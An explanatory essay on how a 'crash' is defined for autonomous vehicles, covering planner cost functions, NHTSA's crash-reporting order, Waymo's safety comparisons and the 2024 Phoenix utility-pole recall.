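# Defining a crash: how everyday safety concepts become formal specifications for autonomous vehicles

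## Why "do not crash" needs a definition

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, without a human driver, while the system is engaged. Robotaxi companies already run such systems on public roads. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its system has driven more than 200 million miles. Almost everyone agrees that these cars should not crash, but a computer cannot fill in what that instruction means the way a person does. It has only its measurements and the conditions that someone wrote for it, so someone has to decide which combinations of position, speed and consequence count as a crash.

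### How the car drives, and where the definition goes

Waymo (2024) sums up the driving task as perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road users will do, and planning a path. Lidar, which measures distance by laser, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras supply colour and text, such as traffic lights and street signs, and radar measures speed even through rain, fog or dust. The software combines this data into a picture of the objects around the car and estimates where each of them may be over the next few seconds. Many times a second, it generates trajectories (paths with speeds attached), picks one and turns it into steering and braking. Large neural networks now do most of this work. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one model predicts what other road users will do and proposes the car's trajectories,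 and a separate onboard layer verifies them.

Engineers need a specification, which is a statement of desired behaviour exact enough for a computer to check or optimise. "Be considerate to cyclists" is too vague for that, but "stay at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist while overtaking" works if someone has also defined "cyclist" and when overtaking begins. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that some tasks are fairly easy to specify, such as picking the picture tiles that contain a traffic light, while for many others the designer's intentions are hard to express in precise mathematical language.

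The smallest piece of a specification is a predicate, a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false from measured data, such as "the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 10 metres". A cost function is a formula that gives behaviour a number, which the planner then minimises. A toy version might read:

cost = seconds lost + 1,000 × contact

Here "contact" is a predicate that equals 1 if the predicted path touches an object and 0 if it does not. A path that loses eight seconds and touches nothing has a cost of 8. A path that loses no time but touches something has a cost of 1,000, so the planner chooses the slower path. A reward function works the same way with the sign reversed, and a learning system tries to maximise its total. A hard constraint is a condition the planner may never break for the sake of another goal. If "never enter a junction on red" is a hard constraint, the planner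 must obey it however much time it would save by breaking it. Waymo uses constraints of this kind in its onboard check, which tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a backstop if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Autonomous vehicle developers need a definition of a crash for planning, training, testing and reporting. The planner's costs and constraints must mark some predicted futures as collisions. Waymo trains its driving model partly in simulation, where the model receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and some rule has to trigger the penalty. Testers need a definition to score a drive. At Waymo, a separate model called the Critic does part of this by flagging poor driving in simulation and on the road. Regulators require companies to report crashes, so an employee has to decide whether an event was one.

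These definitions need not agree, partly because different facts are available at each point. Before a collision, a planner has data on shapes and speeds but not on injuries or repair costs. The employee who later fills in the reporting form may have both the medical complaint and the repair bill. To avoid damage, a planner must therefore estimate it in advance, and *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) proposes doing so from the object's rigidity and size. The same paper observes that road regulations require that nobody come to harm, danger or inconvenience, but do not rank collisions by severity.

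### Contact and damage

Under one natural definition, a crash occurs when the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose behaviour is being specified or scored) touches something. Under another, a crash occurs when that contact physically damages the ego vehicle or whatever it touches. The first definition needs an exception for the tyres touching the road. The table shows which of six events count as crashes under each definition, with that exception included.

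| Event | "Contact" | "Damage" | What most people would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car drives over a plastic bag | Crash | No crash | No crash |
| The car brushes a kerb while parking | Crash | Crash, if the wheel rim has a scratch | No crash, just clumsy parking |
| The car stands still and another driver runs into its rear | Crash | Crash, if anything has a dent | A crash, but the other driver's |
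| The car cuts in, and two other cars collide | No crash | No crash | A crash, and the car caused it |
| The car touches a pedestrian at walking speed, without injury | Crash | No crash | The car hit someone |
| The car passes a stopped school bus and hits nothing | No crash | No crash | No crash, but dangerous and illegal |

The last column is a judgement about ordinary speech and is not based on a survey. Some readers may disagree with the kerb row, but the general pattern does not depend on it.

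Some researchers do use contact to define a crash. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports on a US study that put cameras and sensors into the cars of about 3,400 drivers. Its definition of a crash starts from "any contact" of the vehicle with an object. From about 5.5 million trip files, the researchers extracted 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, a separate category for events that a contact rule would exclude. This approach is sensible for research on risk because an analyst can sort out the trivial contacts afterwards, but a planner has to distinguish trivial contacts from serious ones before it acts.

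The third row shows how much a count of contacts can overstate how often an automated vehicle hits others. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the incident reports that ADS companies file with the US road-safety regulator. In rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, the ADS vehicle struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck, with a wide statistical range of 5 to 23. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. A count of contacts would hold all of these crashes against the automated vehicle, including those in which it was struck. Jang also excluded 38 filings because they described no crash, a category meant for cases such as a suspected contact that turned out to be a pothole.

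A car also cannot always avoid contact. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes an automated vehicle at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side and a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. Every available trajectory ends in a collision. If "no contact" is a hard constraint, it rules out every option, and the planner needs further instructions for choosing between collisions.

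A definition based on damage handles the bag better, but it has its own false positives, mostly because of the way people measure damage. Towing is an unreliable sign of damage because operators collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever its condition. In Jang's data, only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159, even though the ADS vehicle is so often the stationary one. A knocked lidar unit is expensive to replace but a poor guide to how bad the collision was, so Jang's coding rules disregard damage confined to sensors.

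A definition based on damage must also specify whose damage counts. In the older California crash reports that *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analyses, 7.6% of the automated vehicles had no damage. Those reports often describe only the automated vehicle, so the condition of the other vehicle or person is unknown. A rule that counted only damage to the automated vehicle would exclude these events, as well as the pedestrian case in the fifth row.

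Both definitions miss the cut-in and the school bus. Axios (2018) argued in *"Do no harm" is a poor standard for self-driving cars* that a car may cause no accident directly and still create small hazards that make accidents by others more likely. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a law professor, describe cars that are safe only in the narrow sense that they don't run into things, while imposing burdens and risks on everyone else. Their examples include braking suddenly for no visible reason and stopping in a travel lane because the software is unsure what to do. In the school bus case, the harm is only the possibility that a child might have stepped out, which the car's sensors will not register as an impact.

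### Adding injury, fault or intent

Defining a crash as a collision that causes injury would exclude the bag and the kerb, but it would also exclude the pedestrian who walked away. The definition has a precedent in engineering. As Koopman and Widen explain, ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons and leaves out property. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment and the death of animals. Even for people, "injury" leaves unclear whether a sore neck the next morning counts. Jang's rubric for deciding whether a reasonable person would have called the police addresses both problems. It counts any complaint of pain, and it counts striking a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider, hurt or not. The second rule covers cases the first misses, but it leaves open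 whether a touch at walking speed is a "strike".

Counting only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault fixes the rear-end row, but a computer then needs rules for deciding fault. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, provides a set. A collision is not the ego vehicle's fault if the ego vehicle is stationary. It is the ego vehicle's fault if it drives into something stationary or into a vehicle ahead. Contact from the side or from behind is its fault only during a lane change, which the rules define as the car overlapping at least two lanes and drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres relative to its heading. Contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, is always the ego vehicle's fault.

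That last rule classifies the fifth row correctly. Taken literally, it also puts a parked car at fault when a jogger runs into it, which contradicts the rule about stationary vehicles. The rules assign no fault to a car that brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind while still rolling in its lane. They also miss the cut-in, because they assign fault only for collisions involving the ego vehicle. To cover the cut-in, someone would have to define "cause", which means saying what the other two drivers would have done if the car had stayed in its lane.

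Judgments of fault also depend on which account of the crash is used. Jang used a language model to determine which vehicle had struck the other from the companies' own crash narratives, based only on the geometry of the contact. The structured data on contact areas made the ADS vehicle the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model's reading of the narratives gave the same result in 7 of those. Koopman and Widen propose a definition in which whether a loss occurred does not depend on who was to blame. That seems right for counting harm, but it is less useful for a planner or a training reward, which can only change what the ego vehicle does.

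Intent is a difficult test to apply to software. It could exclude the bag, which the car rolls over on purpose because swerving would be worse. US crash statistics use intent this way. According to FMCSA's *Crash Events*, a training page from the federal truck-safety agency, a traffic accident needs a harmful event and must not result from a deliberate act. But a planner selects every trajectory it follows, so either all of its collisions are deliberate or the word needs a new meaning for machines. The official terms also depend on layers of other definitions. ANSI (2017), the classification manual behind them, defines "trafficway" through "land way" and "land way" through "transport way". It leaves out parking aisles, so brushing a kerb in one happens off the trafficway, regardless of whether kerb contact should count as a crash.

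### What the formula leaves out

Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that if you asked people what they want their autonomous car to do, they would say "collision avoidance". Sadigh considers this answer incomplete, because "there are a bunch of preferences that people have". Passengers also want to arrive and not to feel sick on the way, and an extremely cautious car drives too slowly and brakes too often to satisfy either preference. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid hitting something like a plastic bag in the wind.

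The toy cost function from earlier reproduces that car's behavior. Driving through the bag counts as contact and adds 1,000 to the cost, while waiting adds one per second, so the planner will wait up to sixteen minutes rather than drive through. The formula leaves out the people queuing behind. Suppose the same planner could pull into a tight gap in the next lane. Doing so saves four seconds and touches nothing, so the planner does it, and the two cars that collide as a result add nothing to the cost. No engineer decided that their collision was acceptable, but the planner behaves as if one had, because nobody included it in the formula.

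*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that a machine learning objective that covers one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase standing in the way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could disrupt its environment in many other ways.

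Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a strict version. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective. This would raise the machine's score, so the state could not have been final.

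Applied to a car, the theorem implies that the planner would drop every courtesy that slows it down. Real planners search only a limited set of trajectories over a few seconds, and much considerate driving slows the car very little, so an omission from the objective usually does less harm than the theorem permits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also hold that human preferences are too complex to codify, but note that most known cases of a system exploiting a gap in its objective are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective.

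Learning from data does not make the written definition unnecessary. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that no list of variables suffices for good driving, which is why Waymo's model learns how to represent the objects around it. Learned representations help with cases no one listed. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but a model with general knowledge of the world can still prompt the car to turn around. But the company kept its rewards and penalties, its onboard constraints and its Critic, and someone had to decide what each of them responds to. When the Critic flags bad driving, engineers produce better alternatives and retrain the model on them. They do not do this for driving that the Critic passes as normal, unless a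 rider or a neighbour complains.

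## The crash that must be reported to the US government

Before 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received few timely reports of automated-vehicle crashes, and what it received varied by company. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) now requires named companies to report certain crashes. The agency uses the reports to look for defects, and it need not wait for serious injuries to do so, because the underlying statute is meant to prevent them. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty, currently up to $27,874 per violation per day.

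The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The order covers both ADSs and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a human must stay engaged in driving. The reporting rules are stricter for ADSs than for Level 2 systems.

### The definition, clause by clause

Since 2021, NHTSA has defined a crash in essentially the same way, as "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user" or property that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. The definition also counts the company's own vehicle (the "subject vehicle" in the order, the ego vehicle here) as involved if it hits another road user or if it contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact.

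The definition sets no minimum speed or force for a "physical impact". The impact only has to involve "a vehicle", so a collision between two other cars can count. But if a pedestrian jumps out of a robotaxi's way and breaks a wrist on the pavement, the event is not a crash because no vehicle hit anyone.

"Another road user or property" covers almost anything a car can hit, but the drafting is slightly careless. The sentence about involvement mentions property only where *another* vehicle hits it. Read strictly, it doesn't count a robotaxi that drives into a garden wall as involved in a crash, even though the event is a crash. This probably makes no practical difference, because the sentence says "if" rather than "only if", and the reporting criteria expressly include crashes in which the ego vehicle was the only vehicle or struck an object.

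The harm clause contains the word "any", so a scratch on either vehicle is enough. An allegation is also enough. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives information from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA wants the report while the evidence is fresh, and checking the allegation first would delay the report.

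The contribution clause covers cut-ins that lead other vehicles to crash, which definitions based on the ego vehicle's contact or damage miss. A car can contribute through steering, braking, acceleration "or other operational performance", whether or not it was at fault. But someone has to connect it to the collision. If a robotaxi cuts in and drives on, and nothing in its sensor data and no other driver links it to the crash behind, the company has nothing to report.

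The order applies only if the ADS was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Without the 30-second margin, a crash could go unreported because the system handed control to a human one second before impact. The 2025 version also counts failed attempts to switch the system on.

### Which crashes need a report

A company has five calendar days to report an ADS crash with any of these outcomes:

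- a death
- someone's transport to a hospital for treatment
- a strike of a vulnerable road user, which means anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so motorcyclists count
- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle tow-away

The airbag deployment or tow can involve any vehicle in the crash. Until June 2025, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), they had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet that deadline, while the agency often began its own follow-up several days later.

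Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report. The earlier versions of the order required a report of every one of them, but the third amendment added conditions, and they are easy to misread. The crash must have caused property damage. If the company reasonably expects the damage to exceed $1,000, it must report the crash. If it expects $1,000 or less, it must still report the crash if the ego vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. This simplifies to:

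monthly report = property damage AND (damage over $1,000 OR no other vehicle involved OR ego vehicle struck something)

The amendment exempts a crash only if the damage falls short of the $1,000 threshold and the robotaxi struck nothing. A company must still list in its monthly report a $50 scratch that its robotaxi puts on a parked van. It must also report a crash in which someone else hits its robotaxi and the damage is $1,500, whoever caused the crash. Where the wording leaves doubt, the order requires companies to read "and" and "or" in whichever way brings more incidents into its scope.

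Some crashes involving minor injuries do not have to be reported. Suppose a driver taps the back of a stopped robotaxi, causes $400 of damage and complains of a sore neck but does not go to hospital. This counts as a crash because the driver alleges an injury. But it meets none of the criteria for a five-day report, and it does not require a monthly report because the damage is small and the robotaxi struck nothing. The company would have had to report this crash before June 2025 but no longer has to.

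The table applies the order to the six test events, assuming a driverless car with its ADS engaged on a public road.

| Event | Is it a crash? | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives over a plastic bag | No, without damage | No |
| The car brushes a kerb while parking | Yes, if the wheel rim has a scratch | Monthly, however cheap the repair |
| The car stands still and another driver runs into its rear | Yes, if there is a dent or an alleged injury | Five days for an airbag, tow or hospital trip; monthly for damage over $1,000; otherwise no |
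| The car cuts in, and two other cars collide | Yes, if the car contributed or someone alleges that it did | The same as for the rear-end crash |
| The car touches a pedestrian at walking speed, without injury | No, unless someone alleges injury or damage | Five days if someone does; otherwise no |
| The car passes a stopped school bus and hits nothing | No | No |

The kerb and pedestrian rows are the wrong way round by most people's standards, because a company must report a scratched rim but not a car touching a person without harming them. Striking a vulnerable road user is a five-day criterion, but it applies only to events that already count as crashes, and harmless contact does not. In practice, a pedestrian who mentions a bruise or a cracked phone makes the event count as a crash, and the penalties give a company good reason to report a doubtful case.

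The amendment also makes trends harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 537 ADS incidents in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimates that the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. But for the second half of 2025, companies no longer had to report the least costly crashes in which others hit their cars, so some of the drop may reflect the rule change rather than safer driving. The mileage is also uncertain because the estimate scales up Waymo's miles using guesses at its market share.

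### Crashes the car could not influence

Marsh (2026), the chief executive of Robo Shepherd, sent NHTSA *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* in March 2026. The proposal objected that "crash" is a "loaded term" that covers many events a manufacturer cannot influence. Its main example is a stationary vehicle that another driver hits from behind. Marsh argues that mixing such events with preventable failures hides the failures and gives the public statistics that nobody can compare fairly.

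The proposal would replace "crash" with "Reportable ADS/ADAS Safety Incident". An event would qualify only if the automation contributed to it, failed to prevent it or was able to mitigate it. The event would also have to involve a death or serious injury, a strike of a vulnerable road user, the deployment of an airbag or similar device, or a collision or near miss that the system should have avoided. Companies would no longer have to report minor fender benders, or crashes in which another party struck the vehicle while it was stationary or passive. Successful avoidance would have its own category, so that companies received credit for it.

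The complaint about statistics has some merit. Jang found that other vehicles hit ADS cars from behind far more often than the reverse, so a raw count of these crashes mostly reflects other people's driving. But Marsh's test requires someone to judge what the software could have done, and the company that wrote the software would make that judgement first. A stationary car can also be partly at fault, for example if it has stopped in a live traffic lane for no good reason. A company that regarded that car as passive would leave out a crash that NHTSA needs to know about.

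Unlike the order, the proposal would include near misses. Its suggested metrics need more work. Marsh would divide miles by the number of unnecessary stops and treat a lower result as better, but a lower result means more unnecessary stops per mile.

NHTSA replied to this and thirteen other comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published on 26 May in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NHTSA kept the definition, which it had designed to be "both broad and objective" so that companies would make fewer subjective judgments about what qualifies. It also refused to require reports of near misses, because they would create extra work for companies.

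The agency had already conceded part of Marsh's point in the 2025 amendment. It explains in the notice that it intended the new monthly conditions to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary ADS car. After reviewing thousands of reports, it considers fender benders less likely to provide useful information about defects. It accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary, and relies on more severe crashes, consumer complaints and media reports to find those problems.

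This seems a better arrangement than Marsh's for finding defects, because the definition stays broad and the filter depends mostly on facts such as cost and who struck whom. Those facts are sometimes unclear. The company estimates whether the cost is "reasonably expected to exceed $1,000," and Jang found that the structured contact data and the crash narratives often disagreed about which vehicle struck the other. Still, an auditor can check a repair bill more easily than a claim that better software would have made no difference.

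The order is much less suitable for ranking companies. NHTSA acknowledges in the notice that the order is not a programme for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and the agency declined to require total mileage. On the web page that carries the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA cautions that a company with more crashes may simply have driven many more miles. A company with better sensors and data links may also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

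The 2026 notice keeps the third amendment's criteria. NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years. It also plans a separate rulemaking to make the order a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of the order's scope. NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, slightly more than half of them due within five days.

### Police records and instrumented cars

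Most comparisons between automated and human driving match these company reports against police records, which define a crash differently. Police records take their terms from the ANSI D.16 manual, under which a crash requires a harmful event on the trafficway that nobody caused deliberately. The manual sets no minimum dollar amount for damage, so a scratched rim can also count as a crash under its definition.

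The larger difference is in how crashes get recorded. When a robotaxi has a light collision, its sensors detect it and its operator files a report, whereas two human drivers may look at their bumpers and leave without telling the police. States also set their own thresholds for when drivers or police must file a report. As a result, police data leaves out many crashes that fit the manual's definition.

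The SHRP 2 study avoided that problem by recording volunteers' driving continuously. Its researchers then sorted the crashes into four levels. The most severe level includes crashes with an airbag deployment, an injury, a rollover or a tow. The second includes crashes that would be reportable to the police, with damage of roughly $1,500 or more. The third is for minor contacts with little damage, and the lowest is for low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn.

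The kerb strike shows the advantage of grading crashes by severity. Under the NHTSA order, whether the strike must be reported depends on whether it scratched the rim, while a SHRP 2 analyst can record it at the lowest level and exclude it from any comparison where it would mislead. However, a severity scale does not distinguish a car that hit another from one that was hit, and a driver who cuts in without touching anyone is still not counted as having crashed.

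### The same cars under different definitions

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison of this kind. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash data comes from the reports it files under the NHTSA order. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. The rates below are per million miles and include crashes regardless of fault.

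| What counts as a crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's results are good under all of these definitions, but the size of its advantage varies. The two airbag rows differ only in whose airbags count. Waymo's own airbags deployed in about one in six of the crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. That fits with other drivers often hitting Waymo's cars from behind, since the striking car takes a frontal impact, which is more likely to set off its airbags. A company that counted only its own airbags would leave out most of the airbag crashes its cars were in.

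Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller when crashes are defined more broadly. Waymo puts its rates for police-reported crashes, and for any property damage or injury, in downloadable files rather than among its headline figures because it considers serious crashes more important for safety. In an earlier study recounted by Jang, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers over 7.1 million miles in 2024. Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury but 55% lower for police-reported crashes.

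The broadest count, which includes every crash in the NHTSA reports, has no good equivalent for human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo says nobody can estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have collisions that gentle. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would therefore make its cars look worse than they are.

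Researchers try to correct for this by adding estimates of the human crashes that police never recorded. For injuries, Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of crashes go unreported. That leaves 68% in the records, so the recorded rate has to be divided by 0.68. The benchmark of 3.77 therefore implies a recorded rate of about 2.56. Compared with that rate, Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

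The adjustment for under-reporting has a larger effect on the number of crashes avoided. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, and called the data "unequivocal". It reached this figure by subtracting the roughly 182 injury crashes involving Waymo from the 1,023 expected from human drivers, and assuming at least one injured person per crash. Without the adjustment, the difference would be around 510. Some adjustment is clearly right, because people leave some injury crashes unreported. But Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities, and that it has no straightforward way to calculate the uncertainty. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the serious-injury and airbag comparisons, so they do not have this problem.

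For crashes that cause only property damage, adjusting for unreported human crashes can account for most of the measured difference between automated and human drivers. If an automated car has these crashes at the rate found in human police records, it is no better than a human driver before the adjustment. If 60% of human crashes go unreported, the same car has 60% fewer crashes than humans. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which may be a typo for 59.7%. Using the higher figure, the same car would have about 70% fewer crashes than humans.

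Waymo's injury count may also miss some minor crashes, though this is a smaller problem. Waymo says the NHTSA order requires a report of every crash with an alleged injury, but a crash that causes a sore neck and $400 in damage no longer meets the criteria. Waymo may report such cases anyway, as it says that AV companies report even the most minor crashes. If some are missing, they are most likely front-to-rear crashes, which make up 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, or about half. Waymo's advantage in front-to-rear crashes is 48%, the smallest among the crash types with a statistically clear difference, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

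Insurance claims offer another definition, in which a crash counts when someone asks the insurer to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers overall and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. These are third-party liability claims, so a driver who runs into the back of a Waymo would rarely have a strong one. The claims therefore roughly reflect fault, which may be why the property-damage reduction is so much larger than the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes. They also depend on people's willingness to claim and on how insurers settle.

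Whether the human benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles can determine whether an automated fleet looks better or worse than human drivers. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An automated fleet usually has only one of its vehicles in each crash, so Waymo compares it with the vehicle rate. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look about a third worse than humans against the crash rate, but about a quarter better against the vehicle rate.

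To match the police data, Waymo also excludes from its own count legally parked cars, which police record as fixed objects, and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. The second exclusion removes the cut-in, even though it counts as a crash under the contribution clause of the NHTSA order. The comparison remains fair in the sense that the benchmark also omits human drivers who cause collisions without making contact themselves. But if automated cars cause such collisions more or less often than people do, by braking suddenly or stopping in awkward places, none of these rates will reflect the difference.

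## Waymo's damage score and the utility pole

A planner meant to avoid damage has to estimate how much damage a collision would cause. It can't just forbid contact with every object, because roads are full of things a car can hit safely, and sensors also pick up things that aren't solid.

### Harmless contact

*Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2022) reports that in cold weather, condensed exhaust from the car in front can make lidar software detect "ghost" objects. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a shuttle that treated tree branches, roadside litter and steam from a heating system as obstacles and kept waiting for them to disappear, although none of them blocked the road.

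On a busier road, such a mistake can cause a crash as well as a delay. *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding* (2024) reports that detection software in Seoul mistook bushes for vehicles moving into the car's lane, and the car stopped suddenly. Whatever makes a car brake suddenly, a driver close behind may not be able to stop in time. NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its cars braked unexpectedly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of each. Both crashes caused minor injuries.

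The opposite mistake is to drive into something solid, and an object's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it is solid. *Autonomous driving challenge* (2016) gives the example of an empty plastic container bouncing along the road, which software could mistake for a gas cylinder, and proposes using the object's motion to tell them apart. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a small dumbbell in the road lists damage to the dumbbell, which a front tyre had hit. Another Waymo crash report describes contact with cardboard debris that damaged the car.

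A damage score is an estimate of how much harm a contact would do. Suppose that a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (solid) replaces the yes-or-no contact predicate in the toy cost function used earlier:

cost = seconds lost + 1,000 × damage score

A plastic bag with a score of 0.001 adds a penalty of 1 to a path, so the planner will accept a delay of at most one second to avoid it, instead of sixteen minutes. A concrete block with a score of 1 still adds 1,000. If the software puts the chance of a bag at 99% and the chance of a concrete block at 1%, the average score is about 0.011, and the planner will accept a delay of up to about 11 seconds to avoid the object. But the planner now depends on the score being right. If the software mistakenly gives a wooden pole a score of 0.005, the planner will drive into the pole rather than accept a delay of eight seconds.

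Waymo has not published how its real score works. A patent application that it filed in 2016 shows one way to handle the problem, though it isn't evidence of what the fleet runs. Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that autonomous vehicles often stop abruptly or swerve for objects they could simply drive over. In their design, the software first sets aside vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It can also set aside anything already on the stored map, anything outside the lane and anything too tall to drive over. A classifier then sorts the remaining objects into four groups:

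- drivable
- drivable if the car straddles the object
- not drivable
- not drivable but likely to move away, such as a squirrel

Each result has a confidence value, which the software compares with a threshold before the car drives over anything. The training labels can come from watching whether other cars drove over an object, which marks it as drivable, or avoided it. Labels are easy to get this way, but the classifier would learn that a bag is an obstacle if enough drivers swerved around bags.

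Ferguson and colleagues define an object as "drivable" if the car can drive over it without being damaged, and one passage adds that passengers must not be injured. A crash in Los Angeles in December 2024 shows why this definition is too narrow. Waymo reported that one of its cars touched a plastic crate and pushed it into the next lane, where a scooter hit it and the rider fell. An accurate estimate of damage to the car could have been very low, whether or not the software had scored the crate.

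### The alley in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving to pick up a passenger in Phoenix, Arizona, through an alley with wooden utility poles on both sides. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, reports that the poles stood level with the road rather than on a kerb, and that yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. As the car pulled over, it hit a pole at 8 mph. No one was injured. Waymo reported "some damage" to the car, while ABC 17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars* described it as severely damaged.

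This was a crash under both simple definitions, contact and damage. The problem was the estimate the planner had to use before the crash.

Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA on 10 June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles, which was the whole fleet, and puts the share with the defect at 100%. Nobody had to bring a car in, because Waymo owned them all and had already installed new software and a new map. According to the report, a collision with a pole or similar permanent object could occur if all of these conditions held:

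1. The object was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the object and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. There were no other objects near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo left the cause of the defect as "not reported", so any account of the design behind these conditions is partly inference.

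### Where the software stored "solid obstacle"

The condition about the map suggests that, on ordinary streets, the software avoided poles by staying inside mapped road edges rather than by recognising poles as solid. A utility pole on such a street stands behind a kerb. If the map marks the kerb as a hard edge and the planner stays inside it, the car will miss the pole and anything else beyond the edge, whatever their damage scores. In the alley, the poles stood on the same surface as the car, and the map had no edge in front of them.

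That left the damage score, which came from the perception system, the software that detects the car's surroundings for the planner. Software can only score an object it has detected, so the car probably detected something where the pole stood and rated a collision with it as minor. The reason for that rating is unknown. In the patent application's design, a height filter could have removed the pole before the classifier labeled it drivable. Either the fleet's software had no such filter or the filter did not work here.

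A wrong damage score does no harm as long as the planned path stays clear of the object. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, speculates that the car could have driven down the centre of the alley "just fine". On this account, the error mattered when the car pulled over, because the map made the area around the pole look like a safe place to stop.

The condition about other objects is the strangest of the four. If a rubbish bin had stood beside the pole, the car would have steered around the bin and so missed the pole. An observer would reasonably have concluded that the software recognised the pole as an obstacle.

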